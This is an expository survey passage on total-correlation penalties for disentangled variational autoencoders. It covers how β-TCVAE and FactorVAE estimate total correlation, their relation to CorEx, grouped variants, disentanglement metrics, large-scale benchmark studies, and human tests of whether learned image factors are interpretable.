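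Experiments mostly support the argument about reconstruction. On 3D Shapes, a set of 480,000 images of simple objects in a coloured room, Kim and Mnih's best settings for FactorVAE and β-VAE reached similar disentanglement scores, but FactorVAE had the lower reconstruction error, 3,515 against 3,570. Results for the log probability of the data, where higher is better, are mixed. On 3D Shapes, the most disentangled FactorVAE scored −3,520, the most disentangled β-VAE −3,534 and an ordinary VAE −3,517. On the two-dimensional shapes of dSprites, β-VAE scored higher than FactorVAE, −46.1 against −51.9, and the ordinary VAE again scored highest, at −43.3.

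Chen and colleagues also varied the other two parts, removing the penalty on mutual information (α = 0) and replacing the Gaussian prior with a flexible one that could adapt to each factor. Neither change made a significant difference. They concluded that the weight on total correlation matters most. Kim and Mnih tried penalising the distance from q(z) to the fixed prior instead of to the product of the factors' own distributions. Disentanglement was somewhat lower, perhaps because this also forces each factor's distribution into a particular shape, which independence does not require.

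### Estimating total correlation from a batch

Neither method can calculate TC(z) exactly during training. The aggregated posterior is a mixture of one Gaussian per training image, so finding q(z) for a single code requires a pass through the entire data set, and the encoder changes after every step.

As a shortcut, Kim and Mnih tried averaging over a random batch of images instead, but this failed. During training, the encoder's distributions become narrow and hardly overlap, so a code drawn from one image has a tiny probability under the distributions of the others. If the batch omits that image, the estimate of q(z) is far too small. Even with batches of 10,000 images, their estimates of total correlation were negative, which is impossible for a KL divergence.

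β-TCVAE avoids this with minibatch-weighted sampling, in which the batch always includes the image that produced the code. For a batch of M images, with a code z(nᵢ) drawn for each, the estimate is

E[log q(z)] ≈ (1/M) Σᵢ log [ (1/(NM)) Σⱼ q( z(nᵢ) | nⱼ ) ]

A similar formula estimates the distribution of each factor separately. One training step then goes as follows:

1. Draw M images, encode each one as a distribution, and draw one code from each distribution.
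2. Decode the codes and measure how well they reproduce the images.
3. For every pair of images i and j, calculate the probability density of image i's code under image j's distribution, one factor at a time.
4. To estimate q(z), multiply the densities of the factors together for each pair, add up the results over j, and divide by NM. To estimate Πⱼ q(zⱼ), do the addition and division for each factor first, and then multiply. The average difference between the logarithms of the two estimates is the estimated total correlation.
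5. Weight the total correlation by β, combine it with the other terms, and adjust the encoder and decoder to raise the objective.

The fourth step detects dependence because the order of multiplying and averaging matters only when the factors vary together across images.

Chen and colleagues show that the formula underestimates log q(z) on average. However, it can greatly overestimate the total correlation. Suppose ten latent factors ignore the data, so that every image has the same code distribution and the true total correlation is zero. The formula makes q(z) and each of the ten separate distributions too small by a factor of N, so the estimated total correlation is 9 × log₂ N, or about 175 bits for dSprites. This error comes from dividing by NM instead of M, which adds the same constant whatever the network's weights are. It makes the estimate useless as a measurement but doesn't affect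 the direction of training.

Chen and colleagues also derived a stratified version, which estimates q(z) without bias, although its logarithm remains biased. It performed about as well as the simpler formula in preliminary experiments. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Revisit of Total Correlation in Disentangled Variational Auto-Encoder with Partial Disentanglement*, proposed another weighting. The image that produced a code gets a weight of 1/N, its true share of the data set, and the other images in the batch split the rest equally. This estimate of q(z) is also unbiased, and they show that it varies less from batch to batch than the stratified version. For the ten factors that do not depend on the data, this weighting correctly gives zero.

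In *Practical and Consistent Estimation of f-Divergences*, Rubenstein, Bousquet and colleagues (2019) studied the error from approximating the full q(z) with a mixture of encoder distributions from a random sample of images. On average, this approximation overestimates the KL divergence to a known prior. Under suitable conditions, the error shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of images sampled. This rate does not depend on the number of latent factors, but the size of the error can still grow exponentially with the number of factors.

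### Estimating total correlation with a discriminator

FactorVAE trains a third network, called a discriminator, instead of calculating q(z). The discriminator learns to tell real codes from codes in which the factors are independent. Real codes come from encoding images. To make independent ones, Kim and Mnih shuffle each factor's values separately across a batch of real codes, so the first factor may come from one image and the second from another. Each value of a factor still occurs as often as before, but any relation between the factors disappears.

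If D(z) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a code is real, then

TC(z) ≈ E[ log ( D(z) / (1 − D(z)) ) ]

where the average is over real codes. This works because, when the discriminator sees equal numbers of both kinds, the best possible D(z)/(1 − D(z)) is exactly the ratio q(z)/Πⱼ q(zⱼ) in the definition of total correlation.

For the two Gaussian factors with a correlation of 0.8, the code (1, 1) is about 2.6 times as common among real codes as among shuffled ones. An ideal discriminator would give it a 72% chance of being real, and the base-2 logarithm of the ratio, 1.4 bits, is its contribution to the average. The code (1, −1) is about 33 times rarer among real codes than among shuffled ones, so the discriminator would give it a 3% chance of being real, and it contributes −5 bits. But real codes like (1, −1) are rare, and the average over all real codes is again 0.74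 bits.

One training step of FactorVAE updates the two parts in turn:

1. Draw a batch of images, encode them, and draw one code for each.
2. Calculate the ELBO and subtract γ times the discriminator's estimate of the total correlation. Adjust the encoder and decoder to raise the result.
3. Draw a second batch, encode it, and shuffle each factor's values across the batch.
4. Adjust the discriminator so that it better distinguishes the real codes of the first batch from the shuffled codes of the second.

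Training one network against another is often unstable, especially on whole images, because the distributions of real and generated images may hardly overlap. Kim and Mnih's discriminator compares distributions of short codes, which do overlap. With ten latent factors, batches of 64 images were enough for stable training, even when the discriminator had six layers of 1,000 units each.

The discriminator consistently underestimated the total correlation in Kim and Mnih's experiments. The true value still fell throughout training, and fell further with a higher γ, so the estimate was good enough to train the encoder to reduce it. But the underestimation may explain why the two methods need such different weights. Chen and colleagues used β = 6 in their main comparison, which in theory corresponds to γ = 5, while Kim and Mnih got their best average result on dSprites with γ = 40. The networks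 also differed, so the estimator may not be the only reason.

FactorVAE trains a third network besides the encoder and decoder, which β-TCVAE doesn't need. Chen and colleagues had to run FactorVAE for twice as many iterations as β-TCVAE and still found that it performed poorly with fully connected layers. *Discovering and decoding latent mean-field structure with variational autoencoders* uses a related estimator that compares real samples with an equal mixture of real and independent ones. This keeps the learned ratio between 0 and 2, which helps training converge.

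*Towards Better Understanding of Disentangled Representations via Mutual Information* (2019) advises against comparing models by either method's own estimate of total correlation. It recommends a slower calculation that averages over large samples of images. Fitting a Gaussian to the codes and applying the determinant formula is quicker, but reliable only if the codes are nearly Gaussian. Both penalties apply to codes sampled with the encoder's noise, but the means of those codes can be more strongly dependent, so it also matters which are measured.

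### Necessary but not sufficient

Kim and Mnih call low total correlation necessary but not sufficient for disentanglement. If the encoder gives every image the same distribution, q(z|x) = p(z), then q(z) equals the prior, whose factors are independent by design, so the total correlation is zero even though the code holds no information about the image. They also describe a partial version, in which all the factors but one ignore the data. Those factors are independent noise, so the total correlation is again zero, but the remaining factor has to carry all of the code's information about position, size and shape.

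The reconstruction term counters both failures, but it still allows some wrong codes. The earlier learner that stored A and a "differ" bit, instead of A and B, would satisfy both the independence and reconstruction requirements.

A correct code has low total correlation only if the underlying factors are independent. Suppose the two Gaussian factors in the example are correct, and the properties they record have a correlation of 0.8 in the data. With β = 6, the total-correlation penalty is about 4.4 bits for the correct code and zero for a rotated code that mixes the two properties. The mixed code can therefore score better on the objective, even though both codes hold the same information.

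Chen and colleagues claimed that the total correlation term is the reason for β-VAE's success. In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) favour an explanation based on the decoder's geometry. They cite evidence that VAE training tends to produce a decoder in which a small change in one factor alters the image in a direction at right angles to the effect of changing any other factor. They argue that this orthogonality, not statistical independence, defines a meaningful factor, since properties such as hair length and gender are distinct but correlated. If they are right, part of the total correlation penalty's apparent success comes from the autoencoder it was added to.

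### The connection between CorEx and the VAE

CorEx and the VAE penalties have different origins, but Gao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2018), in *Auto-Encoding Total Correlation Explanation*, showed that they are closely related. They start from the CorEx objective for several factors, written here with x for the data and z for the factors:

TC(x;z) − TC(z)

This is the dependence in the data that the factors explain, minus the dependence among the factors themselves.

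Gao and colleagues then assume that the encoder factorises, which means that it draws each latent factor independently once the image is fixed. Ordinary VAE encoders do this. The objective then becomes a difference between two sums of mutual information:

Σᵢ I(xᵢ;z) − Σⱼ I(zⱼ;x)

The first sum measures how well the code as a whole predicts each pixel. The second measures how much information each factor takes from the image. Neither is easy to calculate, so Gao and colleagues replace the first with something that is never larger and the second with something that is never smaller:

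- I(xᵢ;z) ≥ H(xᵢ) + E[log q(xᵢ|z)], where q(xᵢ|z) is a decoder's prediction of pixel i
- I(zⱼ;x) ≤ E[ D( p(zⱼ|x) ‖ r(zⱼ) ) ], where p(zⱼ|x) is the encoder and r(zⱼ) is any fixed distribution

Here p and q have swapped roles compared with the VAE formulas above. Adding up the pieces gives

TC(x;z) − TC(z) ≥ Σᵢ H(xᵢ) + E[log q(x|z)] − E[ D( p(z|x) ‖ r(z) ) ]

The pixel entropies depend only on the data, so they do not affect training. If r is the standard Gaussian prior, the remaining terms have the form of the ELBO, with a reconstruction term followed by a KL penalty. The decoder must also factorise, predicting each pixel independently given the code, which matches the aim of CorEx.

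So an ordinary VAE with these two properties already maximises a lower bound on the CorEx objective. Putting a weight β on TC(z) in that objective gives a bound equal, apart from the constant, to the ELBO minus (β − 1)·TC(z), which is the FactorVAE objective. But two methods that share a lower bound may still find different factors, because the bound may be loose. The CorEx algorithms described earlier also restrict their factors, for example to two values each or to weighted sums, while a neural encoder does not.

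A VAE with a very powerful decoder can learn to model the images by itself and ignore the code. But such a code would score zero under the CorEx objective, because it explains none of the dependence among the pixels.

Gao and colleagues also proposed AnchorVAE, which adds a reward, λ·I(zₐ;x), for information carried by a few chosen factors. In practice this lowers the weight on the KL term to 1 − λ for those factors and leaves it at 1 for the others, whereas β-VAE raises the weight for all of them. The researchers trained a model with 2,048 latent factors on celebrity faces and halved the weight for the first five. These became the five most informative factors, and the researchers judged that they controlled skin colour, the direction of the face, smiling, the amount of hair and lighting. In an ordinary VAE with the same network, the most informative factors mixed properties, such as skin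 colour with hair. This was the researchers' own reading of image sequences, but it suggests that which factors carry the information may matter as well as whether the factors are independent.

### Independent groups instead of independent factors

Two papers from 2025 argue that requiring every factor to be independent of every other is too strict. In the method of Li and colleagues, called PDisVAE, the user divides the latent factors into groups, and the penalty becomes

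D( q(z) ‖ Π_g q(z_g) )

where z_g is the set of factors in group g. They call this quantity partial correlation. It is zero when the groups are independent of each other, however strongly the factors within a group depend on each other. With one group containing all the factors, the penalty vanishes and the method is an ordinary VAE. With one factor per group, it is β-TCVAE.

The penalty has to measure dependence between whole groups, because two groups can be dependent even when each factor in one is independent of each factor in the other. In the earlier XOR example, the third bit is independent of each of the first two, but those two together determine it.

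To test PDisVAE, Li and colleagues made 805 images of a square that varied in position and size. The square never appeared in two triangular areas at the top and bottom, so its horizontal and vertical positions were dependent, while its size was independent of both. PDisVAE, set up with two groups of two factors, put position in one group and size in the other, whereas β-TCVAE mixed position and size in both pairs of factors. After alignment with the true factors, PDisVAE's learned factors explained 54% of the variation in the true ones, compared with 33% for β-TCVAE's and 22% for an ordinary VAE's. However, PDisVAE had the advantage of a grouping that suited the data.

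Li and colleagues divided twelve latent factors into four, six or twelve groups and tested them on celebrity faces, which have no known factors to compare against. With twelve groups, a single factor controlled the background colour and could vary it only along one line through the possible colours. With fewer groups, several factors controlled it together and covered a much wider range, but the four-group model put face colour and hair colour in the same group. In recordings of a mouse's brain activity, six pairs of factors looked best to the researchers. Twelve separate factors showed the same oscillation twice, and four groups combined signals from different brain regions.

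Chen, Xiang and Wang (2025), in *Disentangling Granularity*, reached a penalty of the same form by taking total correlation apart in stages. For four factors,

TC(z) = I(z₁;z₂) + I(z₃;z₄) + I(z₁,z₂ ; z₃,z₄)

The first two terms measure dependence within each pair, and the last measures dependence between the pairs. With more factors, the same step can combine pairs into fours, fours into eights, and so on. Their method, β-STCVAE, penalises only the dependence between groups, and the user chooses the group size. They say this choice sets the "granularity" of the factors, with small groups favouring simple features and large groups able to hold complicated ones.

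Chen, Wang and Zou (2022) presented an earlier version of this idea in *Break The Spell of Total Correlation in β-TCVAE*. They noted that its objective resembles that of a previous method, HFVAE. The main difference is that HFVAE also penalises dependence inside the groups.

In their 2025 paper, Chen, Xiang and Wang trained more than 100,000 models on five image data sets, varying the network size, the number of latent factors and the group size. As networks got larger, the group size with the best ELBO fell and then rose again, in a V-shaped curve. They attribute this to small networks being unable to fit a complete feature into one factor, and large networks learning features too complicated for one factor to hold. Except in some runs on dSprites, a suitable grouping always achieved a better ELBO than β-TCVAE.

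That last result is weaker than it sounds, because a penalty on groups is never larger than the penalty on individual factors and so leaves the model freer to improve its ELBO. This does not explain the V shape, however, since the largest groups would then always do best. β-STCVAE also had higher average disentanglement scores than the methods it was compared with, but its scores varied more from run to run.

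A group of latent factors may correspond as a whole to a concept such as "position" or "background colour", but the penalty doesn't favour any particular axes within the group. Li and colleagues accept this and urge researchers to stop expecting each latent factor to carry one meaning. Neither method can determine from the data alone how many factors a concept needs. Li and colleagues suggest trying different groupings, so the person training the model partly decides what counts as one concept.

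## Do the factors learned from images match known labels?

Most published tests of β-TCVAE and FactorVAE compare their latent factors with the ground-truth factors of a small number of computer-generated image sets.

### The test images

Each black-and-white image in dSprites shows one flat shape. The five ground-truth factors are shape (square, ellipse or heart), size, orientation, horizontal position and vertical position. Each colour image in 3D Shapes shows an object in a room. The six factors are the colours of the floor, the wall and the object (10 values each) and the object's size (8), shape (4) and orientation (15). Both sets include every combination of values exactly once, so the ground-truth factors are independent, which is ideal for a method that looks for independent factors.

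The 3D Faces dataset consists of computer-generated heads. Chen and colleagues used images of 50 people, seen from 21 horizontal and 11 vertical angles under 11 lighting conditions. Kim and Mnih also trained models on 3D Faces, but they treated the factors as unknown and judged the results by eye.

Most of these factors are also human concepts, but some fit poorly. A square looks the same after a quarter turn and an ellipse after a half turn, so no method could fully recover the recorded orientation from dSprites images. Cars3D, another common test set, has only three factors. *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* (2026) lists them as two viewing angles and an ID for each of 183 cars. The ID distinguishes the cars without describing them. Chen and colleagues treated shape in dSprites and identity in 3D Faces as noise and left both out of their scores, although a person would probably notice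 the shape or the face first.

### How to score a match

Higgins and colleagues proposed an early score along with β-VAE. It measures how well a simple classifier can work out which ground-truth factor a group of images has in common:

1. Choose a factor, such as horizontal position. Generate pairs of images that share its value but differ at random in everything else.
2. Encode the images and calculate how much the two members of each pair differ on each latent factor. Average these differences over the pairs.
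3. Train a linear classifier to identify the shared factor from the averages. Its accuracy is the score.

If one latent factor records only horizontal position, its average difference is zero whenever the two images in each pair share that position, and the classifier can learn to detect that zero.

Kim and Mnih found that a model can get a perfect disentanglement score while missing a factor. They trained a β-VAE on dSprites that used three latent factors, for horizontal position, vertical position and size, and ignored orientation. It scored 100% when shape was left out of the test. When pairs of images shared an orientation, none of the differences between their three latent values was zero, and the test's classifier learned to label this pattern "orientation".

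Their replacement, usually called the FactorVAE metric, holds one ground-truth factor fixed across a batch of images. It then measures each latent factor's variance within the batch, relative to its variance over the full data set, and pairs the fixed factor with the latent factor that varies least. After many batches, the metric assigns each latent factor to the ground-truth factor it was paired with most often. The score is the share of batches whose pairing matches this assignment.

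The model that ignored orientation now scores lower. When orientation is fixed, all three latent factors vary about as much as usual, so chance determines which one has the lowest variance. The metric has already assigned that latent factor to position or size, so the vote is wrong. With four equally common ground-truth factors, the model would score about 0.75. By the same reasoning, a model that captures four of five factors perfectly and misses the fifth entirely would score about 0.8.

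The mutual information gap (MIG) needs no classifier. Suppose a test has two ground-truth factors:

- Horizontal position has 32 equally likely values, so its entropy is 5 bits. The most informative latent factor carries 4 bits about it and the next carries 0.5 bits. The gap is (4 − 0.5)/5 = 0.70.
- Size has 6 equally likely values and an entropy of about 2.58 bits. Two latent factors carry 1.9 and 1.7 bits about it. The gap is (1.9 − 1.7)/2.58 ≈ 0.08.

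The MIG is the average, 0.39. The code contains most of the information about size, but its score for size is almost zero because two latent factors both encode it.

More recent papers often report DCI disentanglement, which scores each latent factor, whereas MIG scores each ground-truth factor. Researchers train a predictor for each ground-truth factor and measure how much it relies on each latent factor. A latent factor scores highly if it helps to predict only one ground-truth factor. Two latent factors that both record only size would therefore do well on DCI disentanglement, but the code would get no credit for size under MIG.

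Different metrics can rank the same models in opposite orders. In *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) compared two models trained on 3D Shapes and thought their factors looked about equally well separated. One model scored higher on MIG (0.66 versus 0.33) but lower on DCI disentanglement (0.77 versus 0.94). *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) also used 3D Shapes and reported the best MIG for β-VAE, but the best DCI and FactorVAE scores for DIP-VAE-II, a related method. A high score on a single metric is therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

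### The original results

Kim and Mnih trained ten models at each penalty strength on dSprites. On their own metric, FactorVAE's best average score was about 0.82, compared with 0.73 for β-VAE. Both had a reconstruction error of around 45, so FactorVAE's higher score did not come at the expense of worse reconstructions.

Both methods could find position and size but struggled with orientation and shape, β-VAE especially, and neither captured shape reliably. This fits the score of 0.82, which is close to what a model would get for capturing four of the five factors. Kim and Mnih attribute part of the difficulty to using continuous latent factors, since shape has three discrete values. But a discrete latent factor did not solve the problem by itself. When they gave one to InfoWGAN-GP, a method based on a different kind of image generator, the model used it to encode position, and size was the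 only factor it learned properly.

On 3D Shapes, the best FactorVAE run and the best β-VAE run both scored a perfect 1.00, and image sequences showed that they had captured the ground-truth factors. Across many runs, though, both methods had difficulty separating shape from size.

Chen and colleagues found that β-TCVAE generally had the highest median MIG score, close to the best score by any method. At least half of its runs scored well, but the rest could still score poorly. On 3D Faces, even its worst runs scored above the median for an ordinary VAE. The test left out shape and identity, so it did not measure the factor that FactorVAE handled worst.

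"Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders" also tested whether independence and disentanglement go together, by averaging TC and MIG over 40 runs for each value of β. In β-TCVAE models, lower average TC went with higher average MIG on both dSprites and 3D Faces. The relation was weaker for β-VAE. This was the first substantial evidence for the assumption behind the penalty, but because the results are averages, they don't show whether TC can distinguish a good run from a bad one at the same β.

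### Twelve thousand models

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) is best known for a proof that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible without inductive biases, but most of the paper is an experiment testing the field's methods under the same conditions.

"Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations" compared six methods: β-VAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE, two versions of DIP-VAE, and AnnealedVAE. DIP-VAE pushes the variances of the latent factors towards 1 and the covariances between them towards 0. AnnealedVAE gradually lets more information into the code. Every method used the same network design with ten latent factors. The researchers trained each method at six penalty strengths on seven data sets, with 50 random seeds for each combination, for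 a total of 12,600 models. The seed sets the random choices in training, such as the network's initial weights. The researchers then scored the models on six metrics.

The data sets were dSprites, 3D Shapes, Cars3D, SmallNORB (photographs of toys), and three harder versions of dSprites. The harder versions gave the shape a random colour, put it on a noisy background, or put it over part of Edvard Munch's *The Scream*.

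The methods' scores overlapped heavily, and none was consistently best. A model with a poor penalty strength and a lucky random seed often scored higher than one with a good penalty strength and an unlucky seed. To measure these effects, the researchers tried to predict each model's score from its objective and penalty strength. The objective alone explained 37% of the variance in scores on average, and the two together explained 59%. The remaining 41% was due to the seed.

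So the choice between methods such as β-TCVAE and DIP-VAE matters, but less than penalty strength and luck combined. Penalising TC may still be useful, because all six methods encourage independence in some way, and comparing them cannot show how much they all gain from it. The researchers also fixed the penalty strengths in advance and acknowledge that some methods might have done better with other strengths.

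The experiment also tested whether a classifier needs fewer labelled examples to learn a property from a more disentangled model, as researchers had expected if each latent factor holds one property. For each model, the measure was a classifier's accuracy after training on 100 examples divided by its accuracy after training on 10,000. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably do better on this measure. Locatello and colleagues advise caution about this result because few of the models were well disentangled.

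### Finding the good runs

Some runs do produce good results, and FactorVAE reached a perfect score on 3D Shapes. Anyone can train 50 models, but keeping the best one requires a way to identify it, and every disentanglement metric in the study needs many ground-truth labels or control over the program that made the images. Someone who has those does not need an unsupervised method, or could at least use the labels in training.

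Locatello and colleagues tested whether they could identify good runs without labels, using reconstruction error, ELBO or the TC of the codes. Some of these quantities correlated with some metrics on some data sets, but not consistently enough for a user to rely on. So although Chen and colleagues had found a relation between average TC and average MIG, low TC does not reliably identify the good models.

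Next they chose a method and penalty strength on labelled data and reused that choice elsewhere. In each of 10,000 trials, they took one random seed and found the setting that scored highest on a particular metric and data set. They then trained a model with that setting and a different seed, and compared it with a model chosen at random. A setting picked at random would win about half the time. The table gives the share of trials in which the chosen setting did at least as well as the random model.

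| | Same data set | Different data set |
|---|---|---|
| Same metric | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different metric | 62.6% | 54.9% |

The 80.7% applies only when labels are already available for the data set, and even then the chosen setting does worse than a random model about one time in five, because the new seed may be bad. The more realistic case is a new data set without labels, where the advantage over guessing is small. The 2020 version of the study added an eighth data set and a seventh metric and found much the same, with figures ranging from 81.9% down to 52.7%. Settings transferred well only between dSprites and its coloured version, which are nearly the same data. A later approach that needs no labels is to prefer models whose results agree.

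The researchers reply to the defence that a good run proves a good model exists but doesn't help anyone find it. If the objective favoured codes that match human labels, the models that score best on it should also tend to match the labels best, but in these experiments they did not do so consistently. Training with a good seed may produce a matching code, but someone with labels has to identify it.

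### Independent samples, dependent means

The same study found that penalising the TC of codes sampled with the encoder's noise often makes the dimensions of those codes independent, but not the dimensions of the means. People usually discard the noise after training and use the means as the representation.

Locatello and colleagues measured the TC of both the sampled codes and the means by fitting a Gaussian to 10,000 codes. As the penalty strength increased, the TC of the sampled codes generally fell, as intended, but the TC of the means generally rose. In the 2020 version, the rise was large for β-VAE and β-TCVAE and milder for FactorVAE. The exception was DIP-VAE-I, which directly penalises correlation between the means. A fitted Gaussian captures only linear correlation, so this measure can miss some dependence, but a high value reliably indicates dependence.

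The total correlation (TC) of the sampled codes can be much lower than the TC of their means. Suppose the means of two latent factors have a variance of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.9, and the encoder adds independent noise with a variance of 0.9 to each. The sampled codes then have a variance of 1 and a correlation of only 0.09, which gives a TC of about 0.006 bits, while the means alone have a TC of about 1.2 bits. The penalty is computed on the sampled codes, so it is small even though the means are still strongly dependent. A heavily penalised model may have several latent factors like these, which each carry little information, some of it shared.

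The low TC that a paper reports for its training objective may therefore not describe the variables that a person would look at. Chen and colleagues calculated MIG from sampled codes, whereas Locatello and colleagues used the means, so their MIG scores are not directly comparable.

### Where the penalties stand now

These experiments date from 2018 to 2020, and researchers now use more powerful image generators on the same data sets. Many also use MPI3D, a data set of images of a robot arm holding an object, with seven ground-truth factors. It has a photographed version as well as computer-generated ones, so it is somewhat closer to ordinary images.

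*Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) compares FactorVAE and β-TCVAE with an existing method, DisDiff-VQ, and the paper's own method. The last two are based on diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Each cell in the table below gives the FactorVAE metric followed by DCI disentanglement, averaged over ten runs.

| Method | Cars3D | 3D Shapes | MPI3D |
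|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.906 / 0.161 | 0.840 / 0.611 | 0.152 / 0.240 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.855 / 0.140 | 0.873 / 0.613 | 0.179 / 0.237 |
| DisDiff-VQ | 0.976 / 0.232 | 0.902 / 0.723 | 0.617 / 0.337 |
| Modular compositional bias | 0.877 / 0.365 | 0.975 / 0.837 | 0.708 / 0.458 |

On Cars3D, FactorVAE beats the newest method in the table on the FactorVAE metric but not on DCI. On 3D Shapes, both TC methods trail the newest method, but they don't fail as they do on MPI3D. FactorVAE scores 0.152 on its own metric on MPI3D, where random guessing among the seven factors would score about 0.14. One likely reason is the size of the objects. Locatello and colleagues noticed in 2020 that the objects in MPI3D are so small that their shape was sometimes hard to make out in the reconstructions. Getting a few pixels wrong adds little to an autoencoder's reconstruction loss, even if those pixels contain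 most of what a person would care about.

The gap has since grown. In *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching*, Chi, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a network to turn noise into images along smooth paths, and split each step into one part for each factor. They penalised overlap between the parts instead of TC. On MPI3D-toy, a computer-generated version of the MPI3D dataset, the method scored 0.931 on the FactorVAE metric and 0.710 on DCI disentanglement. The best VAE in the comparison, DAVA, scored 0.410 and 0.300. Chi and colleagues argue that independence is not enough, because latent factors can be uncorrelated and still mix several properties. Their results are consistent with that but do not prove it, because the method also starts from a pretrained image encoder and represents each factor with a list of numbers instead of a single one. Either difference could account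 for part of the improvement.

Small differences in scores between papers deserve little weight. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) reports that adding a sparsity penalty raises FactorVAE's score on Cars3D from 0.708 to 0.752. The table above gives plain FactorVAE 0.906 on the same data set and metric, presumably because the set-ups differ. The gap between the two baselines is more than four times the reported improvement.

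On simpler images, a TC penalty can still match newer methods. In *From Core to Detail*, Galperin and Köthe (2026) found that β-TCVAE had the best MIG of the VAEs they tested on dSprites. Their method, which makes each latent factor change the image in a direction at right angles to the others, equalled that score and varied much less between seeds. The ranking changed with the data set and the metric.

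TC penalties are also combined with other constraints. In *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders*, Baykal, Kandemir and Unal (2024) restricted each latent factor to values from a short learned list, then trained the model with and without FactorVAE's penalty. Adding the penalty raised DCI disentanglement from 0.73 to 0.86 on 3D Shapes, from 0.56 to 0.59 on Isaac3D (a data set of intermediate difficulty), and from 0.34 to 0.46 on MPI3D. FactorVAE with ordinary continuous factors scored 0.72, 0.51 and 0.20 on the same three sets.

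The TC penalty's benefit depended on the rest of the model's design. In a second model, whose encoder chose the discrete values differently, the penalty helped on Isaac3D but lowered the score on MPI3D from 0.33 to 0.29. Models could also score well without the penalty. QLAE, an earlier method that also uses lists of values but has no TC penalty, scored 0.91 on 3D Shapes, compared with 0.86 for Baykal and colleagues' main model. Baykal and colleagues concluded that none of the methods they tried captured all the factors of MPI3D.

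Some researchers no longer treat TC methods as the standard for comparison. *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* (2025) reports a DCI disentanglement score of about 0.80 on 3D Shapes for a new method. It compares this method with β-VAE, as the simplest baseline, and a more recent method, but not with FactorVAE or β-TCVAE. *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* still trains β-TCVAE at six penalty strengths with ten seeds each, following the procedure of Locatello and colleagues.

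None of these scores extends to ordinary photographs. CelebA, a set of about 200,000 pictures of celebrities, is the usual choice for realistic images, but it has no full list of ground-truth factors. Chen and colleagues varied each latent factor of β-TCVAE, looked at what changed in the images, and counted 15 attributes that the model had learned from CelebA, including baldness, face width and the presence of a fringe. Some of the attributes were mixed together. For example, one latent factor added both a moustache and glasses. In Galperin and Köthe's experiments, β-VAE and its relatives learned at most about 20 meaningful features, however many latent factors were available.

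## Do people recognise the image factors, and do they work on new combinations?

Researchers usually judge a model trained on photographs by its latent traversals. They encode an image, vary one latent factor while holding the others fixed, and name whatever changes across the resulting images.

### Naming factors after the fact

Chen and colleagues counted 15 attributes for β-TCVAE on CelebA from traversals. That count overstates the number of separate concepts, because smile shares a latent factor with shadow and moustache shares one with glasses, which leaves at most 13 factors.

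Chen and colleagues moved factors up to six standard deviations from the mean, which a standard Gaussian variable exceeds about twice in a billion draws. At that distance, β-VAE had trouble producing a completely bald head or a narrow face, while β-TCVAE still could. On 3D Chairs, a set of computer-rendered chairs, both methods learned viewing angle, size, leg style and backrest, although β-VAE's leg style did not change consistently from chair to chair. β-TCVAE also learned the chair's material and the rotation of a swivel chair's legs.

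Evidence of this kind is easy to produce because the researchers choose the model, the starting image, the range of values and which factors to show. They can leave out any factor that has no obvious name. A name also describes only the most visible change in the images shown, and the same factor may change something else in another face.

Soulos and Isik (2024), in *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles of the human face processing*, used a stricter procedure. They trained 480 models on CelebA and selected one, a FactorVAE with 24 latent factors, using a score that needs no labels. Both researchers then labelled every factor on 15 different faces. They agreed on a label for 14 factors, accepted one rater's label for two more, and counted the other eight as entangled. Three of the 16 labels were simply "hair" and two were "background". The smile factor sometimes added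 sunglasses, probably because people wearing sunglasses in CelebA tend to be smiling. The raters were still the researchers, but the study is more informative than one that lists only successes because it reports that a third of the factors failed.

Soulos and Isik also compared this model with an ordinary VAE of the same size. The two codes were very similar after each model's factors were recombined linearly (a correlation of 0.92), but varying any one factor of the ordinary VAE changed several properties at once. The two models seem to have encoded much the same information along different axes, and only FactorVAE's axes were easy to name.

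### Asking other people

In *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons* (2021), Higgins, Chang and colleagues asked 300 people to label 11 factors that β-VAE had learned from photographs of faces. For each factor, participants saw how two faces changed as the factor varied, then chose from 16 descriptions, such as "age" and "eye distance", or "none of the above". On average, 32% chose the most popular label, compared with about 12% expected by chance. Agreement ranged from 11% to 71% across factors.

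Some participants disagreed only between close alternatives, such as hair length and hair density, so 32% may understate how similar their impressions were. But six pilot participants had already narrowed a longer list of descriptions to those that suited these traversals, which may have increased agreement. This is a better test than the researchers' own naming because the participants had no stake in the answer, but it shows moderate recognition at best.

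People can recognise a change without understanding the factor behind it well enough to use it. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, tested whether people could use the factors by giving them a slider for each latent factor. Participants saw a generated image and a target, and had to move the sliders until the two matched closely enough. Someone who knows what each slider does can go straight to the right ones instead of experimenting.

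The researchers first tried the task on models whose quality they knew. On dSprites, 15 people completed 75% of the problems with a decoder that used the true factors, 51% with an ordinary VAE and 15% with a plain autoencoder, which has no penalty on its code. In a small pilot, one participant named all five true factors almost immediately. With the VAE, the same person was confused by two sliders that moved the shape diagonally. This is the rotation problem that MIG penalises, and it made the model harder for this person to use.

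Ross and colleagues compared this task with a quiz based on static images. Participants looked at traversals, or at example images grouped by a factor's value, and judged whether that factor was low, medium or high in a new image. The quiz did not reliably separate good models from bad ones. On a data set of curves, people who saw grouped examples scored 81% with the plain autoencoder but only 65% with the true factors. Participants in the pilot said they matched pictures by eye without working out what a factor meant. A person can therefore read a traversal correctly without understanding the factor, which is another reason to distrust traversals as evidence.

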